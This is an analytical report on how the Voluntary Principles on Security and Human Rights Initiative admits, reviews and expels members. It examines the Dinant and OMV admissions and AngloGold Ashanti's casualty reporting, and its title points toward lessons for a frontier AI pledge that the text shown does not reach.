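# The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights: how governments, companies and NGOs admit, review and expel members, and what a frontier AI pledge could take from it

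## What the Voluntary Principles are and who runs them

The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are a short, non-binding text from December 2000. They set out how oil, gas and mining companies should protect their sites without contributing to abuses by the soldiers, police and private guards who guard them. The governments of the United States and the United Kingdom worked out the text with seven companies, eight non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and an international trade union federation. A membership body, the Voluntary Principles Initiative, grew out of those talks. Governments, companies and NGOs all belong to it under one set of rules, and the members can vote to expel any member.

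### Origins

In the 1990s, security forces around oil and mining sites killed and detained people who lived nearby, and companies had no common standard for dealing with those forces. Human Rights Watch's *The Price of Oil* (1999) documented extrajudicial executions and arbitrary detentions by government forces in the oil-producing communities of Nigeria's Niger Delta. Human Rights Watch found that most of these abuses came in response to protests against the multinational companies that produced the oil.

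Companies sometimes provided transport for soldiers. On 28 May 1998 Chevron carried Nigerian soldiers to its Parabe oil platform, which dozens of local activists had occupied, and two of the activists died in the attack that followed. A Chevron spokesperson acknowledged that the company had transported the soldiers in an interview for *Drilling and Killing*, a broadcast documentary by the American program Democracy Now!. In January 1999 soldiers using a helicopter and Chevron boats attacked the Delta villages of Opia and Ikenyan. They killed at least four people and burned most of the houses, according to another Democracy Now! broadcast, *Nigeria Human Rights Watch*. Chevron wrote to the survivors that this had been a "counterattack" after a confrontation between local youths and soldiers posted to one of its drilling rigs.

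The Christian Science Monitor's *British Petroleum Finds Oil* reported claims that BP had given the Colombian armed forces videotapes and photographs of its opponents. BP denied the claims. In 1998, Amnesty International said that BP's security contractor and the pipeline consortium in which BP was a partner had bought military equipment for the Colombian army's XIV Brigade, which had a long record of abuses.

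Bennett Freeman, then a US deputy assistant secretary of state, led the work on a common text. According to Freeman in *The Voluntary Principles at 20*, the companies' home governments seemed unlikely to impose binding rules. But BP and Shell had begun to examine their dealings with security forces, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had begun to talk to both companies. The State Department and the British Foreign Office used their standing to bring the companies and NGOs together. The NGOs accepted that the companies needed security, and in return the companies accepted human rights safeguards on how they obtained it.

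The talks took less than a year. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Principles Oil and Mining Companies Welcomed* (2000) dates their start to February 2000, calls the result "a positive first step" and says much more discussion is needed. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Risk-Based Approach Aligned with the UN Guiding Principles* lists all the founding companies: Texaco, Chevron, BP, Conoco, Freeport-McMoRan, Rio Tinto and Shell. The eight NGOs included Amnesty International and Business for Social Responsibility, which is itself an association of companies. Freeman concedes that the founders launched the text without an agreed framework for governance or accountability. Nearly all the rules on admission, members' obligations and expulsion came later.

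### The text

The Principles have three parts, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, reproduces them in full.

The first part covers risk assessment. A company should find out what could go wrong around a site before it settles its security arrangements, and it should look at the human rights records of the forces it will depend on. If it gives equipment to soldiers, police or guards, it should consider the risk that they will misuse it or that it will end up in other hands, and it should look at what happened after earlier transfers. This duty seems to be a response to the events in Colombia and the Delta.

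The second part covers public security, meaning the host country's police and armed forces. Companies do not command these forces, so most of the duties concern influence and information. For example, a company should record credible allegations of abuse by public forces in its area of operations, report them to the host government's authorities, then follow the investigation and press for a proper outcome.

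The third part covers private guards, over whom a company has much more power because it hires them. Before signing a contract, the company should check the security firm's background, particularly for past use of excessive force. The contract should, as far as practicable, allow the company to end the relationship if there is credible evidence of unlawful or abusive behaviour.

Almost every sentence in the Principles uses "should", and many add a qualifier such as "where appropriate" or "to the extent reasonable". The preamble gives governments the primary responsibility for human rights, yet the operative parts are addressed overwhelmingly to companies and their guards. The requirements for governments and NGOs are much vaguer. As a condition of membership, the Voluntary Principles Initiative asks members to "implement or assist in the implementation of" the Principles, which for governments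 and NGOs mostly means assisting. Its *Categories of Membership* adds an expectation that member governments will bring the practices of their own public security forces into line with the Principles.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) allow any interested party to implement the Principles without becoming a member. The Initiative counts fifteen industry standards that include the Principles as a requirement or a benchmark, among them the mining principles of the International Council on Mining and Metals. Its *Voluntary Principles at 25* (2025) reports that the Principles are used in more than 150 countries. Both figures are self-reported, and "use" can mean anything from a line in a corporate policy to trained guards at a gate. Membership adds obligations to other members: fees, a yearly report, a peer review, and cooperation with the Board if someone alleges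 a breach.

### Legal status

Under the 2024 Governance Rules, neither the Principles nor the rules create legally binding obligations in international or domestic law. The *Participation Criteria*, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2007 membership conditions, end with a "Note on Disputes". In it, members affirmed that nobody should rely on an alleged breach of the Principles when bringing a case against a Participant, the Initiative's word for a full member, before a court or an administrative body. The note left members free to criticise one another, publicly or privately, as long as they respected confidentiality.

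Only members made that affirmation. A villager who sues a company over a shooting never agreed to it, and the note could hardly stop a court from looking at what the company had promised. But an NGO inside the Initiative would go against the terms of its own membership if it supported the villager's suit with evidence that the company had failed to follow the Principles.

It is unclear whether the bar still applies. In December 2025 the Board approved a successor to the 2007 conditions, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations* (2026), which does not include the note on disputes. The Board may have dropped the bar or moved it to another document.

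The text provides one route to legal enforcement by asking companies, where appropriate, to write the principles on private security into their contracts with guard firms. A guard firm that breaks such a clause breaches its contract with the company, but people living near the site usually could not enforce the clause themselves.

### Members

The Initiative sorts its members into three pillars: governments, companies and NGOs. Trade unions took part in the founding talks but have no pillar of their own. The company pillar is open to businesses that extract or develop natural resources, now including those in renewable energy and large-scale agriculture. Private security companies cannot join, even though a third of the Principles' text is about them. The Initiative refers them to a separate body, the International Code of Conduct Association. All new members start as Engaged members, on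 probation and without a vote.

Until the members lifted the condition in 2006, a company or NGO could take part only if its home government did (BSR, 2006). The members then included sixteen companies and the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the Netherlands.

On 24 October 2026, the Voluntary Principles Initiative listed 33 companies, of which 29 were full members and four (Aris Mining, Canacol Energy, Gran Tierra Energy and OMV) were Engaged. Many of the companies are large oil and mining groups, such as BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell, Glencore, Rio Tinto and Vale. Nine governments are full members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mozambique is Engaged. Norway and the Netherlands are no longer on the list. The NGOs include Human Rights Watch and International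 Alert, both founders, and smaller groups from Africa and Latin America. Twelve other organisations, including the Red Cross and the OECD, attend as observers.

For the twentieth anniversary, Freeman counted ten governments, 32 companies, 14 NGOs and nine observers. The government and company pillars have hardly grown since, but the NGO pillar has. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *From Global Dialogue to Country-Level Implementation* (2026) lists seven NGOs that had recently become full members and puts the whole network at more than 80 members and observers.

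### Plenary, Board and Secretariat

The Plenary, made up of all full members, is the main decision-making body. It meets in person at least once a year, most recently in London in March 2026. It approves the annual work plan, can change the rules, and decides whether to suspend or expel a member. Its minutes go into a password-protected part of the Initiative's website, so outsiders do not normally learn how a vote went.

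The Board, which the 2024 rules still call by its older name, the Steering Committee, runs the Initiative between Plenaries. Each pillar picks two to four members for two-year terms and holds four votes, whatever its size. When the Board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs eight of the twelve votes, including at least two from each pillar, so three votes against from a single pillar can block it. In October 2026, Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States held the government seats. BHP, ExxonMobil, Fortescue and TotalEnergies held the company seats, and Pact, Green Advocates, the New Nigeria Foundation and Mozambique's Centro para Democracia e Direitos Humanos held the NGO seats. A government always chairs the Board, for one year at a time.

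The Secretariat handles applications, meetings, reports and the website. It is small for a body with this many members. The Initiative's page lists five staff, including the executive director, Steven Malby, who came from the human rights department of the British Foreign Office.

### How the Plenary votes

Under the 2024 Governance Rules, the Plenary first seeks consensus, meaning that no full member present objects. If that fails, the matter can go to a formal vote, with one vote per member. To pass, a proposal needs support from at least 75% of the full members present or represented by proxy in each pillar.

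If all 29 full company members on the October 2026 list took part, three quarters would be 21.75, so 22 would have to agree and eight could block a proposal. Of the nine full government members, seven would have to agree and three could block. Eight companies could therefore defeat a proposal that every government and every NGO supported.

Lower attendance makes blocking easier. The quorum is 51% of each pillar, including proxies. If 16 companies took part, 12 would have to agree, so five could block. If six governments took part, two could block. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote because the rule measures yes votes against everyone present.

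These thresholds matter most when the vote is about a member. A company would avoid expulsion if about a quarter of the other member companies opposed it. As a partial safeguard, members with a relevant financial or material relationship to the member under discussion must recuse themselves. Expulsion was even harder under an earlier version of the rules. FIDH's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* describes the decision as requiring consensus among everyone except the complaining member and the accused, so any other member could block it.

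The 75% rule may be out of date. At the end of 2024 the Board approved moving the Initiative's legal seat from the Netherlands to the United States. The Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026) explains that the move allows it to merge with the Dutch association that had handled its money, at lower cost and with less bureaucracy. In the same month the Board approved the Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), under which the Plenary votes on ending a membership "in accordance with the VPI's bylaws". The Initiative does not appear to have published those bylaws, which may keep the 75% threshold or replace it. The Governance Rules of May 2024 remain the latest public statement of how the Plenary votes.

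### Main rule changes

- 2007: the Plenary adopts the Participation Criteria.
- 2019: the Initiative creates the Engaged category for companies, as the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026) records.
- May 2024: the Initiative adopts the current public version of the Governance Rules.
- December 2024: the Board approves the Compliance Review Process.
- July 2025: the Initiative approves the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Framework for Admission of New NGOs* (2025).
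- December 2025: the Board approves the Membership Obligations in place of the Participation Criteria.

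## Admission: Dinant and OMV

A company joins the Initiative in two stages, first as an Engaged member and later as a full member with a vote. At both stages, admission depends mostly on the company's promises and the systems it has in place, and the rules do not require a clean record. The Initiative admitted Dinant and OMV although campaigners had accused them of involvement in killings.

### The application

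Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 Governance Rules, an applicant company writes to the Secretariat and explains why it wants to join now, whether soldiers or police guard its sites, and how it has handled earlier security and human rights problems. It also describes how it checks its own performance, including any independent assurance, which is optional. A privately owned company names every shareholder with 5% or more of the votes. All applicants name their directors and senior managers and declare whether any of them has held high public office in the past five years or has a relative, including a cousin, who has.

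The Secretariat comments on the application and sends it to the Board, which also considers public information about the company. The review typically takes several months. The Board can put further questions to the applicant, but only about the two entry criteria. The company must commit to implementing the Principles. It must also recognise a responsibility to protect its sites in a way that respects human rights, follows local law and takes account of international standards, particularly on the use of force.

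A company under criminal investigation could make both commitments on the day it applied. The Board assesses whether the applicant can keep them and could count a bad record against the company, but the rules let the Board decide how much weight to give that record. A rejected company may ask for reconsideration or apply again at any time.

The Governance Rules are inconsistent about who approves applications. One clause has the Board approve them on behalf of the Plenary, while another puts their approval on the agenda of the annual Plenary. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's Engaged Corporate Membership Process, which the Board approved in December 2025, clearly gives the Board the votes on both entry and full membership. If the Board follows it, an NGO without a Board seat no longer has a vote on a new company.

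### Probation

An Engaged company can attend most meetings and read internal documents. It pays half the fee of a full member of the same size, although under the 2024 rules the Board can ask it to make up the difference once it becomes a full member. Under the 2025 process, it has two to five years to seek full membership. The 2024 rules allowed only one or two annual Plenaries, with a possible extension of up to twelve months.

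The company normally gives its first implementation review, a presentation of up to two hours, within the first year. All members and observers may attend, and two members, at least one of them from another pillar, question the company. Members then send recommendations to the Secretariat, which drafts an implementation plan for the Board to approve. The plan lists specific actions, typically with deadlines of nine to twelve months, and the company checks in with the Secretariat after six months. The company then reports in writing and answers questions in a videoconference. After that it can request full membership, and the Board reviews the request for a month before voting.

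Nearly all the evidence in this process comes from the company itself. The template for the written report suggests a total of at least 2,100 words across five topics, including risk assessment and dealings with private guards. The company describes third-party assessments only if it has had or plans any. It may invite the Board to visit its sites. The 2024 rules allowed the Board to gather facts independently before a company became a full member, using a method the members would agree on, but the 2025 process does not mention this power.

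To pass, the company must have made "reasonable progress" on the plan. If it falls short, the 2024 rules call for every effort to help it comply, with the goal of eventually approving it. Probation seems designed much more to help companies meet the standard than to exclude them.

### The ten duties of a full member

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's Membership Obligations of December 2025 require a Participant to:

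1. promote the Principles publicly;
2. proactively implement them or assist in their implementation;
3. attend the annual Plenary and, as resources allow, other official meetings;
4. communicate publicly about its efforts at least once a year;
5. send the Secretariat an annual report, normally by 30 April;
6. prepare and present an implementation review;
7. take part in dialogue with other members and observers;
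8. give timely answers to reasonable requests for information from other members;
9. pay the annual fee;
10. take part in the Compliance Review Process when the Board asks it to.

Engaged members have nine duties, which are the same except that a single duty to follow their own pillar's requirements replaces the fifth and sixth.

Only the second duty directly concerns how a company guards a mine or a plantation. A company could fulfil the other nine while its guards abused people living nearby.

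The seventh and eighth duties at least let members question each other. A member may hold back information for legal, confidentiality, safety or operational reasons, and it owes answers only to other members, not to people who live near its sites. A sympathetic NGO member may not pass those people the Initiative's documents either, because members agree not to give these to outsiders unless the law requires it. Members also agree not to quote or attribute what others say in the Initiative's proceedings.

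### New commercial ties

An applicant could try to win members' votes by offering them business. The Governance Rules prohibit members from entering into new commercial financial relationships with an applicant "immediately before" it applies or during the review. A mining company could not, for example, hire an NGO member to train its guards while the members were considering its application. The rules set no period for "immediately before", so it is less clear whether a contract signed six months earlier would count.

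The applicant's obligation is weaker. The applicant should avoid new commercial relationships with members "to the extent practicable", and must promptly disclose any it does enter into in an amended application. The same contract could therefore put the member in breach of the rules but not the applicant.

Older ties fall outside the ban, and the rules on recusal only partly cover them. The general rule applies to votes about a "fellow Participant", and an applicant is not yet a Participant. A separate clause covers applicants, but only for conflicts that arise when companies or governments fund NGOs. Read literally, the rules would let an oil company vote on the admission of its joint-venture partner. Members may well recuse themselves anyway, but the Initiative does not publish recusals.

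### Dinant

Dinant makes snacks, cooking oil and household products, and it grows oil palm in the Aguán and Leán valleys of northern Honduras. It adopted the Principles in 2013, when companies outside the extractive industries could not join the Initiative. According to Dinant (2022), it also prohibited its guards from carrying firearms at its plantations, mills and factories that year, which went further than the Principles. In May 2022 it became the first agribusiness to gain full membership.

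Peasant groups and palm oil companies have fought over land in the lower Aguán valley, the Bajo Aguán, for decades. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for lending to companies, agreed to lend Dinant 30 million dollars and paid out half of it in 2009. In January 2014 the group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about IFC projects, published an audit of the loan. The audit recorded allegations that at least 102 people linked to the peasant movement were killed between January 2010 and May 2013. Specific allegations tied 40 of these deaths to Dinant's properties, its guards or its security contractor. People from the peasant movement were also alleged to have killed at least nine of Dinant's security staff.

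The ombudsman found that the IFC had underestimated the risks of land conflict and violence when it approved the loan, and had then failed to supervise the project properly. The ombudsman did not determine who was responsible for any of the deaths.

Members admitted Dinant eight years after the audit was published, so they could have read it. Dinant said in its announcement that a group of NGOs, companies and governments had voted to admit it, but did not name the body or give the vote count. It is therefore unclear whether anyone objected, or whether members thought the allegations were false, outdated or a reason to admit the company.

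Dinant has since cited its membership when accused of murder. In early 2023 it faced accusations over the killing of Omar Cruz Tomé, the president of the Los Laureles peasant cooperative, and his father-in-law. In a statement that February, Dinant (2023) blamed the accusations on a misinformation campaign by Plataforma Agraria, an alliance of peasant organisations. It denied any part in the killings, said it had never resorted to violence, and said armed trespassers were shooting and killing its employees. It called for credible investigations and offered to engage with the police and the prosecutor. It also described itself as a leader in respect for human rights and a full member of the Initiative "pursuant to a vote by NGOs, private corporations, and governments".

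The vote is weak evidence on that point. Members voted on the company's efforts to apply the Voluntary Principles, and they did so nine months earlier, so they could not have known about these two deaths.

Dinant also reports on itself as a member. In its report on 2024, it wrote that trespassers illegally occupied more than half of its palm plantations, that there were no pending cases against it, and that it had trained 1,556 people on the Principles that year. Its table lists 163 of them as security staff and 725 as residents of nearby communities. Dinant also wrote that nobody had ever used its grievance system to allege a human rights abuse by an employee or contractor. People can complain anonymously through boxes in the villages, by email, through the website or to Dinant's social staff. But someone who believed that the company's guards had killed a relative might not want to report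 it to the company. Others have made many allegations in public, so the lack of complaints probably has more to do with who uses the system than with what has happened in the valley.

The strongest outside evidence in the report is an audit by two assessors from the law firm Foley Hoag, who visited Dinant's palm farms and processing plants. Dinant says that they confirmed its commitment to the Principles and that it has since made all the improvements they recommended. The audit took place in July 2022, two months after Dinant became a full member, so the members did not have its findings when they voted.

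Dinant's case shows that a company can be admitted despite serious allegations, even ones recorded by a World Bank Group body. It also shows that a company can cite its membership to defend itself on matters that members never examined. The case does not establish whether Dinant's guards killed anyone, or whether membership has made the plantations safer. A ban on guards' firearms could have saved lives if Dinant enforced it, but Dinant introduced the ban nine years before it became a full member.

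### OMV

In 1997 the Austrian oil company OMV took a share in a consortium that was exploring for oil in southern Sudan during the civil war. The Swedish company Lundin ran the operations. OMV sold its share in 2003. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that has belonged to the Initiative since January 2003, government forces and allied militias committed war crimes to secure the consortium's oil operations. PAX estimates that 12,000 people were killed and 160,000 displaced.

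Two former Lundin executives, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, have been on trial in Stockholm since September 2023 for complicity in war crimes. Prosecutors say the two men asked Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security at an exploration field, and that bombings, killings and the burning of villages followed. Both men deny the charges. The hearings ended in May 2026, and the court expected to rule in late December, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026). The charges concern a company's dealings with a host country's army, which the second part of the Principles covers.

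OMV is not on trial in Sweden, but in May 2024 PAX and an Austrian group, the Centre for the Enforcement of Human Rights International, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against former senior OMV executives. *OMV AG executives accused of complicity in war crimes*, on the campaign site Unpaid Debt, argues that OMV shares responsibility because it held about 26% of the consortium and of the votes on its joint operating committee, enough to block any relevant decision. It adds that the committee regularly received security briefings and that OMV's managers never opposed the way the consortium was run. OMV denies any wrongdoing and points out that Lundin managed the day-to-day operations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria* (2024).

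#### The vote

OMV was admitted while the Austrian complaint was still open. The Plenary seems to have voted on its application. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Plenary* (2025) lists OMV among the new members "voted in by VPI Members" at the London meeting of 18 to 21 March 2025. The UK government likewise reports that Mozambique won its vote for Engaged membership at the 2024 Plenary in Washington.

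PAX voted against OMV and explained why in a written statement on 21 March, which appears in its *2025 Annual Report* to the Initiative. PAX argued that the whole consortium bore responsibility, that no survivor had received any remedy, and that none of the companies had ever agreed to meet the affected communities. PAX had been inviting OMV to discuss the matter since 2010, and OMV had refused.

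One objection was enough to prevent consensus, but in a formal vote under the 75% rule, the NGO pillar could block the application only if more than a quarter of its members present withheld support. The Initiative has not published the vote count, so PAX may have been the only NGO to withhold support, or the pillar may have fallen just short of blocking the application.

OMV does not appear to have answered PAX's objection in public. OMV's *Combined Annual Report 2025* contains a general commitment to address human rights harms the company is involved in and, where necessary, to remedy them. The company's human rights policy requires security arrangements consistent with the Principles. OMV also had independent experts assess its departure from Yemen in 2025, including its responsibility for harm there and what remedies it should consider. PAX wants OMV to face up to its past in Sudan in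 a similar way and to hear from the victims directly.

#### After the vote

Austrian prosecutors closed their investigation in the summer of 2025. A spokeswoman told the Austrian press agency that prosecutors had not substantiated the suspicion. She said they had to examine individual acts because Austria had no offence of "war crimes" at the time. VOL.AT's *Investigations Against OMV Employees Dropped* adds that Sudanese victims and the two organisations had asked a Vienna court to order that the investigation of the 16 accused continue.

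The closure helps OMV, but it does not resolve PAX's main complaint. PAX was asking whether OMV had properly examined its part in what happened and talked to the survivors. A company can fail to do that without committing a crime, and prosecutors look at whether particular people committed particular crimes. However, PAX's report for 2025 does not mention the Austrian decision, so a reader could think the criminal case against OMV was stronger than it was.

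PAX accepted that it had lost. It said in a statement that it hoped OMV would now examine past harms as well as future ones, and that members from all three pillars would press the company to do so. In its report for 2025, PAX wrote that OMV was still failing to address the issue. It also wrote that budget cuts had forced it to reduce its workforce by two thirds, and that it could no longer give the Initiative substantial staff time.

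### Clean records and scrutiny

Members could treat admission as a reward for good conduct, or as a way to bring companies with poor records under scrutiny. The entry rules fit the scrutiny view better, because an applicant makes commitments and then faces two to five years of questions and recommendations. Outsiders are more likely to see admission as a reward, and Dinant's 2023 statement encouraged that view. PAX, in its report for 2025, worries that the Initiative could become a source of legitimacy for companies and governments with dubious human rights records.

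A clean-record test would be hard to apply. If an accusation were enough to fail a company, opponents could keep out almost any company that works in a conflict zone. If only a criminal conviction counted, Dinant and OMV would probably both have passed. A standard between the two would require the Initiative, which has a Secretariat of five people, to investigate disputed killings, some of them decades old. A strict test would also exclude the companies the Principles were written for. Chevron and BP both faced accusations over their dealings with soldiers when they helped draft the text.

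So there is a good case for letting such companies in, provided that the scrutiny is real. Members must engage with each other in good faith, so OMV's admission gave PAX a right to engagement that it had lacked for fifteen years. PAX says this had made no difference by the end of 2025, but PAX is a party to the dispute, and that was early in a probation that could last until March 2030. Still, if the NGO that knows the most about OMV's past has no staff to pursue it, another member will have to, and it is not clear that any of them wants to.

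The Initiative also asks Engaged companies mostly about the present. The template for the implementation report covers policies, risk assessments and dealings with security forces, but it has no heading for past harm or remedy. The Board could use the implementation plan to fill this gap, for example by asking OMV to meet survivors from Sudan before it seeks full membership. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Board has done so, because these plans are confidential unless the Initiative approves their release.

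The members have the most influence over a company just before they grant it full membership. In Dinant's case, they could have postponed the vote by about two months to wait for an outside audit.

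## Annual reports and implementation reviews

After admission, members account for their conduct mainly through the annual report and the implementation review. Each member writes its own report and chooses most of what goes into its review presentation. The rules do not require independent assurance of either.

### What companies must report

Companies write their annual reports under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Reporting Guidelines*, which the Board last approved in December 2025. The guidelines have 17 headings in four groups:

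- Commitment: (1) the company's public statement of support and its part in the Initiative; (2) how it promotes the Principles among its staff and contractors; (3) how it promotes them internationally.
- Policies and procedures: (4) its relevant policies; (5) how it assesses security and human rights risks and uses the findings; (6) how it reports incidents involving guards, police or soldiers; (7) how it applies the Principles when it hires guards; (8) how it investigates incidents and provides a remedy.
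- Country implementation: (9) the countries it has chosen to report on; (10) its talks with local people and authorities; (11) its contracts with guards and arrangements with public forces; (12) training and outreach; (13) how it reviews progress at its sites.
- Lessons and additional reporting, all optional: (14) lessons and plans; (15) the protection of human rights defenders; (16) its part in the Initiative's working groups in individual countries; (17) gender and vulnerable groups.

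Most of the required headings concern procedures. Under heading 8, for example, a company describes how it investigates incidents but does not have to describe any incident. Requests for results appear mostly in optional guidance notes beside the headings, with a reminder to keep legal, safety and political concerns in mind. No heading requires a company to report how many people guards, police or soldiers killed or injured. A company could therefore follow the guidelines without mentioning that soldiers shot people at its mine that year.

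The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* suggests six categories of performance indicators, such as risk assessment and public security, but lets each company choose the indicators. Companies should assess a reasonably representative sample of their sites, which may include both problem locations and quieter ones, but nobody else has to approve the sample. Under the guidelines, the reports are not meant to grade members against each other, which would be hard anyway because every company uses different indicators.

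Governments and NGOs file reports under their own guidelines, which were stricter than the company guidelines in one respect. Under the versions in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 Governance Rules, governments were to describe the points that other members had raised in their last review, and NGOs were to summarise the findings of theirs. The company guidelines have no heading for this. NGOs must also disclose every payment they receive from other members, and the Board must review these disclosures. The rules do not similarly require anyone to check whether a company's report is true.

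### AngloGold Ashanti's report on 2025

AngloGold Ashanti's *Report to the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights Initiative 2025* (2026) contains more than the guidelines require. The company runs gold mines in Africa and South America and has subscribed to the Principles since 2007. It relies on police or soldiers almost permanently in Colombia, Tanzania, Ghana, Guinea and Egypt. Its report follows an older set of 14 headings and adds tables of deaths, injuries and protests.

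| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Community members killed | 0 | 10 |
| Community members injured | 4 | 19 |
| Company security personnel killed | 0 | 0 |
| Company security personnel injured | 14 | 29 |
| Protests | 30 | 31 |

The casualty figures cover only incidents in which security personnel intervened. AngloGold Ashanti writes that illegal mining also caused deaths and injuries when they did not intervene, but does not say how many. It counts protests on consecutive days about the same issue as one protest, so the 31 protests could cover many more than 31 days.

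#### The deaths at Obuasi

Nine of the ten deaths and 14 of the 19 community injuries happened in one incident at the Obuasi mine in Ghana, in the first quarter of 2025. According to AngloGold Ashanti, illegal miners trying to break through the perimeter fired on public security personnel, and soldiers fired back. The company says that its own security staff were not involved, that it cooperated fully with investigations by local and national authorities, and that it offered humanitarian assistance to those affected.

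The company does not say what the investigations found or whether they have ended. Under the Principles, companies should follow such investigations and press for a proper outcome, which is not quite the same as cooperating with investigators. The company also gives no account from the miners or their families, so readers have only its word that the miners fired first.

#### The beating at Geita

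The reports are supposed to encourage candour, and AngloGold Ashanti's account of an incident at the Geita mine in Tanzania is an example. Two private guards struck a man, whom the company describes as a "deforester", with sticks as he tried to flee. The company writes that an internal investigation confirmed the guards had used unnecessary force, and that both lost their jobs.

But the beating is hard to find in the company's figures. AngloGold Ashanti lists four injuries to community members at Geita, all of them illegal miners. Three slipped and fell while trying to escape, and the fourth was hurt in a struggle when guards caught him. Either the company described the beating in milder terms, or it left the one injury it found unjustified out of its total of 19.

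The beating is also the only event that the company calls "VPs-related" (related to the Voluntary Principles). It does not apply that label to the nine deaths at Obuasi. AngloGold Ashanti's *2025 at a glance*, a page of headline figures, gives zero human rights incidents under the Principles for 2024, although four community members were injured that year. The company seems to count an incident only when it concludes that someone broke the Principles. An investor who saw only the headline figure would not learn about the injuries it leaves out.

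#### Agreements and training

AngloGold Ashanti writes that all its agreements with public and private forces must refer to the Principles. It describes only one, a memorandum on the use of public security forces in Guinea, which that country's Ministry of Mines and Geology signed in 2020 and is now reviewing with the company. AngloGold Ashanti does not reproduce the text or say whether a similar agreement covered the soldiers at Obuasi. Nor is it clear whether those soldiers knew about the Principles, because the company briefs or trains government forces before deployment "where practically possible".

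The company reports that 4,145 security personnel received training on the Principles and human rights in 2025. This total combines its own staff, private guards and public forces. The company does not say how many were soldiers, how long the training lasted or how many security personnel received none.

#### What an outsider could confirm

An outsider could check the reported deaths against press coverage, statements by the Ghanaian authorities and families' accounts, and could ask the Guinean ministry about the memorandum. The training total and the company's compliance with the Principles would be much harder to check. The company assesses its compliance every year but does not report the results, even though the Initiative's accountability framework says that a company's report will include the findings of its own review.

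AngloGold Ashanti's reporting on the Principles may have some outside assurance. The company writes that its performance on the Principles forms part of its sustainability reporting, which is externally audited, but it does not name the auditor or say whether the audit covered the casualty figures. It also says it complies with the Conflict-Free Gold Standard, an industry standard for gold mining. *Keynote speech by Edward Bickham* (2015) explains that companies applying that standard in a conflict zone must provide independent assurance of how they implement the Principles. AngloGold Ashanti does not say whether any of its mines is in such a zone.

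Still, the company disclosed ten deaths that the guidelines did not require it to report. A less open company could have made its report look better by leaving out the tables.

### What the public gets to see

The Board approved two documents in December 2025 that set different defaults for publishing company reports, though both leave the decision to the company. Under the reporting guidelines, a company's report goes on the password-protected part of the website, and on the public part only if the company chooses. Under the accountability framework, reports are public unless the company marks them confidential, in which case the Initiative encourages it to provide a public version without the sensitive information.

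The guidelines also say that the public version may differ from the one the company files. They do not require the company to mark any changes or even to say that it made them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether AngloGold Ashanti's public report is identical to the one that members received.

On 17 June 2026, seven weeks after the 30 April deadline, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Reports* page listed 18 reports. The table compares them with the full members listed on the Initiative's *Who we are* page and with the reports on its *2024 Annual Reports* page.

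| Pillar | Full members in 2026 | Public reports on 2025, by 17 June 2026 | Public reports on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 29 | 14 | 29 |
| NGOs | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Governments | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 18 | 40 |

One of the three NGO reports on 2025 came from Centro Guaman Poma de Ayala, which is an Engaged member rather than a full member. That leaves 17 of the 58 full members, or 29%, with a public report on the list. Eight of the 58 had only recently become full members, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's account of the 2026 Plenary, and may not have had to submit a full report for 2025. Without them, the share is 34%.

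The June figure probably makes companies look worse than they are, because the Initiative adds reports as members submit them. For 2024, 26 of the 29 current full company members have a public report. Three more company reports for that year came from Equinor, Sherritt and Tullow, which are no longer on the member list. Governments and NGOs have a much poorer record, with 11 public reports between them that year.

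If a member's report is missing from the Initiative's list, the member may have failed to file, it may have filed confidentially, or the Initiative may not have added the report yet. PAX's report on 2025, for example, is on the Initiative's website but was not on the June list. A member that fails to file can lose its vote, but outsiders cannot tell whether a member broke the rule or asked for confidentiality.

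The Secretariat also publishes a yearly summary of the reports. Under the 2024 Governance Rules, the summary highlights good practice and progress and may not refer to specific members. All full members receive the draft for "agreement and sign-off" before publication, according to the reporting guidelines.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPSHR in Practice* (2025) announced the summary for 2024, which drew on 36 reports. The announcement reports that "several companies" set up women-only consultation groups and that members introduced independent oversight of security providers. Both could be valuable, but the announcement doesn't name the companies, so a reader cannot ask people near their mines whether these measures helped. It also doesn't mention any deaths or injuries.

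### How an implementation review works

The Board approved the current procedure, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Framework*, in December 2025. Members present in roughly this order of priority:

1. Engaged companies;
2. members that have had a significant human rights incident;
3. volunteers;
4. members that have acquired operations the Initiative has never reviewed;
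5. members that have never presented, starting with those that joined earliest;
6. members that have presented before, starting with those that did so longest ago.

An incident moves a member up the list only if the member or the Board asks for a presentation on it. The deaths at Obuasi would seem to qualify AngloGold Ashanti for an earlier review, but an NGO without a Board seat could not trigger one on its own. The Secretariat keeps a register of who has presented, but the framework has no provision for publishing it. The framework also sets no maximum interval between reviews, so a member that has already presented could go many years before presenting again.

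The member sends its slides to the Secretariat at least 14 business days before the session. The Secretariat may suggest improvements, which the member can ignore. The two peer reviewers, at least one of them from another pillar, receive the slides at least seven days before the session.

The session lasts 75 to 90 minutes. The member speaks for 15 to 20 minutes, then responds to the reviewers for 10 to 15. Up to 30 minutes of open questions follow, with priority for the reviewers. These parts take 65 minutes at most, which should leave some time to spare.

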